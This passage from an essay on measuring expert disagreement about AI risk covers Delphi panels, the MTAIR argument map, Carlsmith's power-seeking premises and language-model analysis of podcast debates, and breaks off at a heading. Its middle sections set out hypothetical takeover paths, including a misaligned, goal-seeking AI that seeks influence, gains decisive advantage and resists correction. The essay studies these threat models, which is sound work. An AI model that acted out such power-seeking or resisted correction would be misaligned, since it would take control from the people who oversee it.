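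### What the experts wanted and what they expected

Eight statements asked for separate ratings of probability and desirability. These were the panel's averages, where 1 means very unlikely or very undesirable and 5 means very likely or very desirable:

| Statement (shortened) | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Strong global governance of AI exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
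| The EU creates citizen panels or similar bodies for AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| The EU's AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation drives innovation elsewhere | 2.64 | 1.86 |

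Ojanen and colleagues call the main pattern a desirability-probability gap. The experts most wanted strong global governance and new forms of citizen participation, but did not expect either to happen. Asking them only whether they supported these policies would not have revealed the gap.

The gap is smaller than the paper's description of these policies as "most improbable" suggests. Both averages are just below the neutral level of 3, and more than a quarter of the experts considered strong global governance likely. The experts rated severe restrictions on larger models as less likely than either policy. The two scales also measure different things, so the difference between their averages has no clear meaning.

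More importantly, the gap is between how much the experts wanted global governance and how much those same experts expected it, so it shows shared pessimism rather than disagreement between camps. The averages also don't show whether the experts who most wanted global governance were the ones who least expected it.

The team asked experts to rate how probable each policy was, although Turoff had recommended asking about feasibility. A policy may face no serious obstacle and still be unlikely because governments prefer something else, so a low rating does not show why an expert thinks a policy is unlikely. An expert who gives citizen panels a low rating could think that they would not work, or that they would work but politicians do not want them. Someone with the first view might give up on citizen panels, while someone with the second might campaign for them.

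### Where the panel split

The dispute closest to AI safety was over the restrictions on larger models. Few experts thought them likely, but the panel disagreed about whether they were desirable. Of the 21 who rated desirability, ten were in favour, six were neutral and five were against. One written answer suggests a reason for the disagreement. The respondent argued that a safety perspective is insufficient on its own because the concentration of power is the major risk, and that policy should shape open AI development. On that view, restricting open-source models could make the concentration of power worse.

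The second round revealed more divisions. Asked whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, the panel leaned slightly against, with a wide spread and an average of 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. One respondent called the discussion of safety partly reductive but also "the framework that can enable international cooperation". About 58% wanted the EU to regulate computing power, chips and other infrastructure directly, and 21% did not. Answers in this round varied most on the importance of a new scientific body, such as an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The middle half of those answers spanned three points on the scale.

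Most experts gave similar ratings when asked how large the risks from AI would be over the next two decades, with an average of 3.95 out of 5. But their comments showed that some were thinking of near-term harm to society and others of long-term existential risks. As with the two researchers at 20%, similar answers hid a disagreement, which the team discovered only because each question had a text box.

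For most of the other splits, the study cannot show whether the experts disagreed about facts or values, because the experts never rated one another's arguments for importance or confidence, as Turoff's fifth step requires. For example, the ratings do not show how many of the five opponents of restrictions doubted that large models are dangerous, and how many accepted the danger but feared concentrated power more.

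### Why the study cannot measure belief change

The sixth step is missing too. The experts did not reconsider their first answers, because the second questionnaire had different questions, mostly about specific policies. It also included only general findings from the first round, not the full results.

Ojanen and colleagues chose this design because the first round had produced a great deal of text, and they wanted more detail on policies and a wide range of views, without pressure to conform. They also let new people join in the second round, who had no earlier answers to revise. The design is well suited to collecting positions, but it cannot measure belief change.

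Even if the team had repeated a question, the averages would have been hard to compare because the panel changed. Suppose the 12 returning experts rated a statement 3 both times, the ten who left had rated it 2, and the seven newcomers rated it 4. The average would rise from 2.5 to 3.4 although nobody had changed their mind. Such a large distortion is unlikely, since the team found no systematic differences between newcomers and returning experts, but following individuals would avoid the problem. The team knew who had answered twice, so it could have asked the 12 returning experts a few of the same questions again to get a small before-and-after comparison.

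The study also stopped before the third round, where Turoff expected people with strong views to start taking their opponents seriously.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues then ran a much larger Delphi in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to misaligned AI. Rounds took place in September, October and November, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. Many panelists work on the subjects that divide AI safety researchers. For example, 125 claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes.

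The experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause by 2030. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it.

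"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy, which is a much lower threshold than in discussions of existential catastrophe. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it stayed above 10% for five of them.

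Unlike the European team, Saeri and colleagues gave their experts detailed feedback. In the second and third rounds, panellists saw charts of the group's answers, the other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. They could then revise their own ratings.

Some experts clearly read the comments, because they argued with them. One complained that others had overlooked how often users deliberately provoke toxic content. Another dismissed as "hand-waving" the claim that bias comes from developers' choices of data and training, and compared holding developers responsible for users' behaviour with blaming knife manufacturers for stabbings. Turoff wanted this kind of exchange, although the panel did not rate the arguments separately.

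However, the article does not compare ratings between rounds, so it does not show whether they shifted or converged. The authors write that a Delphi can reduce artificial disagreement by clearing up misunderstandings, but they give no figure for this effect here. Their data are public, so other researchers may be able to calculate the changes.

To save time, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance. Unchanged ratings are therefore weak evidence of firm beliefs, because an expert may have reconsidered a rating and kept it, or may simply have clicked through to the next page.

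### What the rankings preserve and what they hide

The published ranking starts with the five risks that the panel considered most severe. Severity runs from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
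| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The five have nearly the same average severity but differ in their probability of catastrophe, because the same average can result from a few disasters and many minor harms or from mostly moderate harms. Asking for the whole distribution preserved this difference, which a single severity score would have lost.

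Averaging across experts hides much more. The 95% confidence interval around the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average and not the spread of opinion. But it allows a rough estimate of that spread. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, the standard deviation of their answers was about

(26.4 − 16.9) / 3.92 × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

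The spread of the estimates is larger than their average. Since no estimate can be below zero, many experts must have given very low probabilities while others gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that opinions diverged sharply on the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

The comments show what some of the disagreement was about. According to an AI-generated summary of the comments on misalignment, produced before the third round, some experts considered it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current AI designs. One expert argued that any harm would come from human values imprinted on a model, because AI has no goals of its own. The division resembles Field's contrast between AI as an agent and AI as a tool, but an average does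 not show it.

As with p(doom), experts could give the same number while imagining different events, such as a cyberattack that causes more than $100 billion of damage or a pandemic that kills more than a million people. The paper acknowledges that its brief description of pragmatic efforts could also have led experts to imagine different policies.

The severity ranking is harder to interpret because different groups of experts rated different risks. Experts estimated severity only for subjects they claimed to know, so 163 were eligible to rate the lack of transparency and only 34 to rate environmental harm. People may specialise in a risk because they already worry about it. The order changed when all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth by severity. The most common choice,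 weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

The study set an explicit test of consensus for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly (the supplement gives this second threshold as 50%). Agreement was strongest at the extremes. The ratings met the test in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

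The rule may have contributed to this pattern. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the ratings must be 5, so the second condition is met or nearly met, whereas a median of 3 gives no similar guarantee. However, the first condition is harder to satisfy at the top of the scale, where there is only one neighbouring level.

Saeri and colleagues usefully distinguish the remaining disagreements about who is vulnerable to a risk from those about who is responsible for it. The first kind is largely factual and could be resolved with better evidence, while the second depends largely on value judgments, such as how much blame belongs to a company that supplies computing power for a system someone else misuses. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi could only identify.

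Many of the panellists co-authored the article, which is some evidence that they accepted its account of the group's views. But a panellist could co-author it and still hold views that differ from the averages it reports.

### Reasons or the majority

If a Delphi panel's ratings converge, there are at least three possible explanations: some people were persuaded by a good argument, some noticed they were in the minority and moved towards everyone else, or some left. Turoff warned that when organisers fail to explore a strong minority view, the dissenters often drop out, leaving an "artificial" consensus. Fifty-eight of the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' study did not complete all three rounds, so any test for convergence should compare only the ratings of those who did.

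Anonymity protects panellists from a domineering colleague, but they can still see what most of the group thinks. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright review social psychology and identify two pressures towards consensus that remain: people want to fit in (normative pressure), and they treat other people's answers as evidence (informational pressure). Bolger and Wright add that a panellist's confidence may impress others as a sign of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise.

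Experiments support the worry about majorities. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory study, seeing a summary of the group's choices, without any reasons, substantially influenced how people revised their answers to multiple-choice questions. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) likewise found that participants tended to follow the majority.

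New information also changes people's answers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise their answers. When the usual summary of the group's answers also included a relevant fact, people changed more answers and their revised answers were more accurate. Telling people how their own answers ranked within the group did not improve on the usual summary. The result for added facts is encouraging for the policy Delphi, which is supposed to circulate facts and arguments, but a relevant fact about a general-knowledge question is easier to supply and recognise than a decisive argument about AI.

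It may also matter whose opinions people see. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* tested this with patients and health professionals, who scored 79 outcomes to decide which ones studies of prostate cancer should measure. Some saw only their own group's scores, others saw both groups' scores separately, and the rest saw them combined. The variability of the scores did not differ significantly between the first and second versions, or between the second and third. AI experts who already know which camp they belong to might react more strongly to seeing scores separated by group than the patients and health professionals did.

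Bolger and colleagues tested how the size of a simulated group affected people's forecasts. People changed their minds more often in the smallest and largest groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size did not affect how much their forecasts improved.

Moving towards the majority can be sensible, because agreement among well-informed people who reached their views independently is evidence that they are right. Agreement among AI safety researchers is weaker evidence, because they read many of the same papers and often know one another. A panellist who has already considered the majority's arguments learns little from a chart showing that most people still accept them.

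Saeri and colleagues showed their experts the charts and the comments together, so even a detailed comparison of the rounds could not separate their effects. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning experts to see only the charts, only the comments, or neither, as a baseline. Dividing the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities equally would put 40 in each group. By the calculation used for Field's reading experiment, comparing final ratings between two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, or roughly 17 percentage points. Comparing how much each expert's ratings changed would reveal smaller effects.

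## Argument maps: the MTAIR project

A Delphi panel produces ratings and comments, but the ratings don't show how the comments bear on one another, as an argument map would. Each node in the map is a claim, and each link shows that one claim supports or undermines another. For example, "advanced AI will seek power" might be supported by "power helps with almost any goal" and undermined by Thorstad's point that most people don't rob banks. Someone who rejects the conclusion can trace the links back to the claims they disagree with, some of which will be cruxes.

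Some maps also contain probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an unwanted event, such as damage to a reactor core, and work backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. An AND node requires all of its inputs, while an OR node requires only one. If two independent failures each have a 50% probability, an AND node gives 25% and an OR node gives 75%, so choosing the wrong type would triple the estimate or cut it to a third. An early map of this kind for AI, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), traced how a self-improving AI could seize control from humanity.

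### Cottier and Shah's diagram

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) drew a map of the claims they considered both important and controversial, to help researchers find where they disagreed. The map's boxes include questions such as whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead to other questions, dangerous scenarios and approaches to research.

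The question about agents is a good example of a crux. A researcher who expects a single goal-directed superintelligence has reason to fear that it will resist correction, and to want something close to a proof of alignment before anyone switches it on. Another who expects a collection of specialised AI services has less reason to fear resistance or to want such a proof. A third might choose "defer" because nobody has defined "agent" clearly enough. The diagram also connects the speed of progress to research strategy, since a sudden jump in abilities would leave less time to find mistakes by trial and error.

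Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows in their diagram stand for evidence or loose relations, not logical implications. They also left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within AI safety, such as the idea that people will use AI where failures could be catastrophic. A sceptic from outside the field might reject those premises, and the diagram would not show that disagreement.

One reader pointed out that the diagram covered accidents but not the misuse of AI, and had no node for whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Another asked why an arrow led from agent-like AI to humans losing out economically, and the author who replied was no longer certain of the original reason. The same author had left out a different arrow because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget", so a missing arrow doesn't necessarily mean that the mapmakers saw no connection.

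### From a diagram to a model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend this diagram and turn it into a probability model. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier joined the team. It began with a year of funding from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Manheim (2021) presented a preliminary version in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and asked for criticism. The team then published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

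The team took the structure mainly from published arguments and its own understanding of them, then revised it after comments from outside researchers. The map divides into modules, each with a smaller map inside:

- analogies and general assumptions about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about AI;
- paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human mental work;
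- the speed and suddenness of progress around HLMI;
- learned optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues goals of its own;
- the effects of different kinds of safety research;
- the ways in which HLMI could lead to catastrophe.

An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one node should change the probability of the next. The first node does not have to cause the second. The arrows never form a loop, so software can work through the map from the assumptions to the outcomes.

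The plan was to collect probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and estimate the probability of each outcome by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the software would settle every node at random, using its probability given the earlier nodes. If 500 of 10,000 runs ended in catastrophe, the estimate would be 5%. Users could then look for cruxes directly by changing one assumption and seeing how much the result changed.

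### One path to catastrophe

Cottier, Eth and Martin (2021), in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, describe the last part of the map. One of its paths starts from the assumption that HLMI will be agent-like:

1. HLMI acts like an agent that pursues goals.
2. It seeks influence because influence helps it to achieve them. Analogies with organisms, companies and states also bear on this step.
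3. The project with the leading HLMI becomes able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. Governments, laws and other AI systems fail to prevent this.
4. The HLMI uses the opportunity.
5. The HLMI is misaligned, developers have failed to correct it, and an existential catastrophe follows.

Cottier, Eth and Martin show how one might quantify part of the third step. Suppose the leading project starts with 0.1% of world output and doubles in size every month while the rest of the world stands still. After ten months it would produce half of world output. In the model, if its lead over competitors lasts longer than that, it takes over without a fight. The result is a lower limit on the chance of decisive advantage, because a project might also gain control through manipulation, as some political leaders have done with few resources of their own.

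Someone who rejects the first step could still expect one of the map's other bad outcomes. If the HLMI does whatever its makers want, they could tell it to seize power, which also leads to the fourth step. If nobody gains a decisive advantage, three other bad outcomes remain. Many misaligned systems could gradually steer civilisation off course, or they could collectively take power. The third outcome requires no technical failure of alignment, because the systems do what people want but competition between people destroys most of what they value. Two researchers who both reject the standard takeover story could therefore still disagree about the overall risk, and the map would show why.

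The map was weakest on whether HLMI will be agent-like, which is where one of the best-known disputes begins. That module was still unfinished, so the path above started from a node whose arguments were missing. Cottier, Eth and Martin also acknowledged that their logic was too black-and-white. It did not allow for humanity recovering after temporarily losing control, or for a world in which some systems are aligned and others are not.

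### Getting numbers from experts

MTAIR could use experts' probabilities only if the experts understood its nodes in the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021) gives the example of asking whether "mesa-optimizers", the map's systems with learned goals, will emerge. Researchers disagree about what the term means, so they would be answering different questions. People who are not already worried about the problem may be unable to answer, which would bias the sample towards those who are.

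The team therefore began with a card-sorting exercise. Participants grouped cards bearing AI safety terms, explained their choices and added cards for anything missing. The interviewer asked how the groups related and whether other people would agree. This could bring out hidden assumptions before anyone assigned numbers to them. But the team had tried the method only internally and had not found a clear way to present the results except in long qualitative discussions.

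Englander wrote in 2021 that the project had not yet done much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation. The 2022 summary report describes initial software that could accept probabilities. A later article from the project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, presents a working probability model of Carlsmith's argument rather than the full map. Users can set their own probabilities with sliders and compare them with those of Carlsmith's reviewers. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, has since tried to automate building such models from text.

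### Carlsmith's premises and his reviewers

The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a much simpler map, with six premises in a single chain. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect the world. The probability of each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain by 2070:

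0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Twelve reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* considered the same argument, most of them in 2021. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table compares six reviewers' estimates with those of Carlsmith and the 2023 superforecasters. "Failures" means that misaligned systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.

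| | APS feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
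| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Like the two hypothetical researchers at 20%, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave the same overall risk, 2%, for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but expected misaligned ones to do great damage. The engineer expected APS systems to be built but doubted that misaligned ones would do great damage. Raising the probability of APS systems to 100% would increase the product of Wallace's probabilities from about 2% to 17% and barely change the engineer's. Raising the probability of trillion-dollar failures, given the earlier premises, to 100% would increase the engineer's product to 23% and leave Wallace's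 at about 2%.

People may disagree less about the first premise now than they did in 2021, since attendees of the 2026 Summit generally expected AGI long before 2070. Treating the premise as certain would multiply Wallace's estimate by ten but Kokotajlo's by only 1.3.

The table can also break a large disagreement into parts. The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 25 times the superforecasters'. The disempowerment premise alone contributes a factor of 8, the failures premise 2.6, and the final premise about 2.4. Together these would make a gap of nearly 50, but the superforecasters gave higher probabilities for the first three premises, which halves it. The two sides differ mainly over whether society could recover after serious damage, so work on AI timelines would do little to bring them together.

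The final premise raises a different kind of dispute, which more data on how often AI systems fail could not resolve. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) describes the premise as largely a matter of philosophy or ethics, because it asks how bad a future under AI control would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it only 50%, partly because the AI systems' values might turn out better than human ones.

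### What can go wrong with a long chain

Carlsmith recognised that splitting an argument into many steps could bias the final probability downwards. People may avoid giving very high probabilities, and each extra premise below 100% reduces the product. They may also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises are true, and so judge the next one as if it were unrelated to them.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that society is competent and a 50% chance that it is incompetent. A competent society has a 10% chance of serious AI failures and, separately, a 10% chance of being unable to contain them. For an incompetent society, both chances are 90%. Each problem then has an overall probability of 50%, and someone who treats them as independent will multiply these to get 25%. The correct probability of both is

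0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41

The premises share a cause, so learning that serious failures have happened should raise the probability of being unable to contain them from 50% to 82%. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if people enter 82% for the second premise. Carlsmith's argument requires conditional probabilities of this kind, but people may not supply them.

Kokotajlo's answers fit this worry. His six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% and was concerned about the bias himself. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%. That gap is weaker evidence because the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on the next.

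The same problem arises when a mapmaker pools experts' estimates node by node. Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a usable probability for every premise. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the results gives 11.2%. The second figure is twice as high because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise were often pessimistic about others, and the first calculation loses that pattern.

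Carlsmith's main reply is that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true. He tried a version with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in six steps. A better test would randomly assign people to the long or short version.

A similar dispute arose over a model of cyber risk, when a critic suggested asking experts directly about the final outcome. Krys, whose team had built the model, replied that narrower questions had worked better in its workshops with experts. But Krys treated the reliability of combining those answers into a final estimate as a separate question. A chain of premises can therefore help find a disagreement even if it produces a poor forecast.

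The product also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as power-seeking by systems that fall short of Carlsmith's definition of APS. Carlsmith therefore considered 5% a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. He didn't treat the number as precise. With low and high guesses for the premises, the result ran from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

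### Who chooses the premises

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, did not accept the six-step structure and called the 5% estimate much too low. He gave probabilities for only three claims (85%, 95% and 95%), which multiply to 77%. Like Lifland, he thought many things must go right for humanity to survive. A comparison of premises cannot fully represent this disagreement about which premises to list.

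The choice of structure also changes how people's uncertainty about their own probabilities affects the median estimate of risk. Suppose someone thinks the right probability for each of two premises is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. If catastrophe requires both premises to be true, its probability could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with a median of 9% and a mean of 25%. If the premises are instead steps that must both succeed for humanity to be safe, the median risk of catastrophe is 91% and the mean is 75%. Someone who looks only at the median would find the uncertainty reassuring in the first case and alarming in the second, but in both cases the mean is the same as if each premise had a probability of 50%.

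*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* demonstrates this with Carlsmith's numbers. As the uncertainty around each premise increases, the median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The article argues that decisions should depend on the mean, so the lower median does not indicate lower risk. This argument assumes that errors in the six estimates are unrelated. The article concedes that they are probably related, but its model does not account for this.

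The article treats the choice between the two structures as uncertain too. A map in which safety requires a specific list of successes may leave out the possibility that people avoid catastrophe through improvised responses. But if many groups can build dangerous AI and any one of them can cause a catastrophe, Soares's structure is more natural. The article suggests building both models and comparing them, which would at least let people disagree openly about the structure.

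Even when a map has room for several arguments, mapmakers must decide when two people are making the same claim. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* lines up related claims from 14 sources but warns that the matches are not exact. Merging such claims into single nodes makes a map readable but hides differences that might be cruxes. Mapmakers still face this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and their probabilities as contested.

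### Better reasoning and changed minds

Much of the evidence for argument mapping comes from teaching. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week university seminar in which students practised diagramming arguments from philosophy papers. The students improved on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The gain is large, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and weekly feedback may have helped as much as the diagrams.

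The study measured how well students analysed arguments, not whether they changed their opinions on a disputed question. A better reasoner may simply find better arguments for the same view. The students also spent weeks drawing their own maps, whereas most of MTAIR's readers only looked at a map drawn by others. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same arguments about AI risk as either a map or ordinary text, and record their probability estimates before and after.

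MTAIR's elicitation work aimed to understand debates rather than settle them, and the project reported no before-and-after measurements of anyone's beliefs. The later model lets users enter probabilities and explore the consequences, but the article reports no data on whether users then revised those probabilities.

The article cites a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California, as evidence that models can bring opponents together. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with the platforms. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on the same plan, which later became state law. The example is encouraging, but the account comes from people who were involved, and there is no comparison group. The organisations may also have accepted a common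 plan without changing their beliefs about its effects, and AI safety researchers have no such plan to consider.

The superforecasters came closer to providing a measurement. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. But other forecasters joined after the first stage, so any difference between the first and final medians would reflect both changes of mind and changes in the group, as in the European Delphi.

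Carlsmith updated only "somewhat" after seeing their results. Their written arguments had not moved him much, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how to weight the considerations rather than which ones existed. An argument map is good at listing considerations, but its nodes may not capture why people weight them differently.

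He had already raised his own estimate of the overall risk from about 5% to more than 10% in a note he added to the report in May 2022. The note gives no new probabilities for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had reconsidered.

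## Language models that extract premises from recorded debates

The MTAIR team read arguments and drew the links between claims by hand, which limited how many people's views they could cover. Language models can process far more text. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used them to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast made about the risks of AI. A 2026 revision of the study covers nearly 500 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Each guest talked to Fridman, typically for two to three hours, rather than debating other guests, and the researchers compared their arguments afterwards.

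### From an interview to a chain of premises

At each step, DeepSeek and Claude did the task separately, then GPT-4.1 checked both answers against the source and wrote the final version.

The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI, leaving out what Fridman said. From each summary they extracted the guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind each one. The first version of *Why They Disagree* classified premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The revision separated forecasts from other factual claims and replaced "moral" with "evaluative", which covers any judgement that something is good or bad. The models also added premises that the guest did not state but the argument seemed to need, and marked these as implicit.

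On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. For each of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the models answered three questions:

1. Could one person hold both conclusions? If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
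2. Which premises contradict each other?
3. Would a contradiction disappear if the speakers settled a different one? If not, it is a "root".

The models classified 7,526 pairs as disagreeing. A root resembles a double crux, but settling it might remove the contradictions that depend on it without changing either speaker's conclusion.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One of the pairs consists of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who are near opposite ends of the range of doom estimates. The models found 15 premises in LeCun's argument. The main ones, in shortened form, are:

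- Superintelligence will emerge gradually, through a series of smarter systems (forecast).
- Developers can therefore add guardrails step by step, starting with systems as smart as a cat (causal).
- Many groups will build AI, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue (causal).
- Social species have an innate drive to dominate, but people have little incentive to build one into AI (factual).
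- Countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history (factual).

LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Yampolskiy's chain has eight premises, including these:

- Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual motion machine (definitional).
- AI systems will keep improving, and will eventually modify themselves and interact with malevolent actors (forecast).
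- A guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a century or more (causal).
- Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (factual, implicit).
- Existential risks allow no second chance (factual).

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control. The models found seven contradictions between the two chains. The three root contradictions concern whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance.

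Koçak and colleagues say that LeCun and Yampolskiy do not differ over values, because both treat extinction as unacceptable. But neither chain contains an evaluative premise, so the models had no values to compare. The two men also seem to apply different standards of safety. LeCun compares AI with turbojets, which engineers made safer over decades without starting from a general safety principle, while Yampolskiy wants a permanent guarantee. Someone could believe both that the risks are manageable and that no guarantee is possible, in which case the pair of claims should have failed the first of the three questions. If the two men do disagree, part of their dispute may be about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values.

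### What the disputes turn on

To find out which kinds of premise cause the most disagreement, the researchers compared the roots with what would be expected by chance. Of the 23 premises in LeCun and Yampolskiy's chains, 12 are factual. If contradictions were spread randomly across the premises, about 52% of the roots would be factual, but only one of the three is. The table gives the averages for the debates about existential risk, jobs, and AI's effects on human relationships.

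| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Jobs: share of roots | Relationships: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 39% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative | 17% | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitional | 5% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Causal premises and forecasts account for two-thirds of the roots about existential risk. The low share of factual roots is less surprising, since the study defines a factual premise as one the speaker treats as needing no justification, and people tend to start from facts their opponents accept.

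The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so the researchers resampled conclusions instead of pairs. The causal share of roots was still 11.5 percentage points higher than chance would produce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9). This method treats conclusions by the same guest as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The finding about values is weaker than it looks. Of all the contradictions about existential risk, 16.1% were evaluative, close to the 16.6% expected by chance. Disagreements over values were unusually rare only among the contradictions that the models classified as fundamental. At that step, DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final classification in only 72.5% of cases.

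The researchers also had the models group chains that relied on the same causal story. The most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. On the optimistic side, ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and five argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as an artefact its makers can predict and control, while pessimists see a complex process that produces abilities and failures nobody planned. This resembles Field's contrast between tools and agents, though here the researchers matched the two sides' stories by hand, based on their own interpretation. The most common optimistic story is also mainly about timing, so a guest who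 held it in 2018 may no longer hold it.

### Premises that nobody stated

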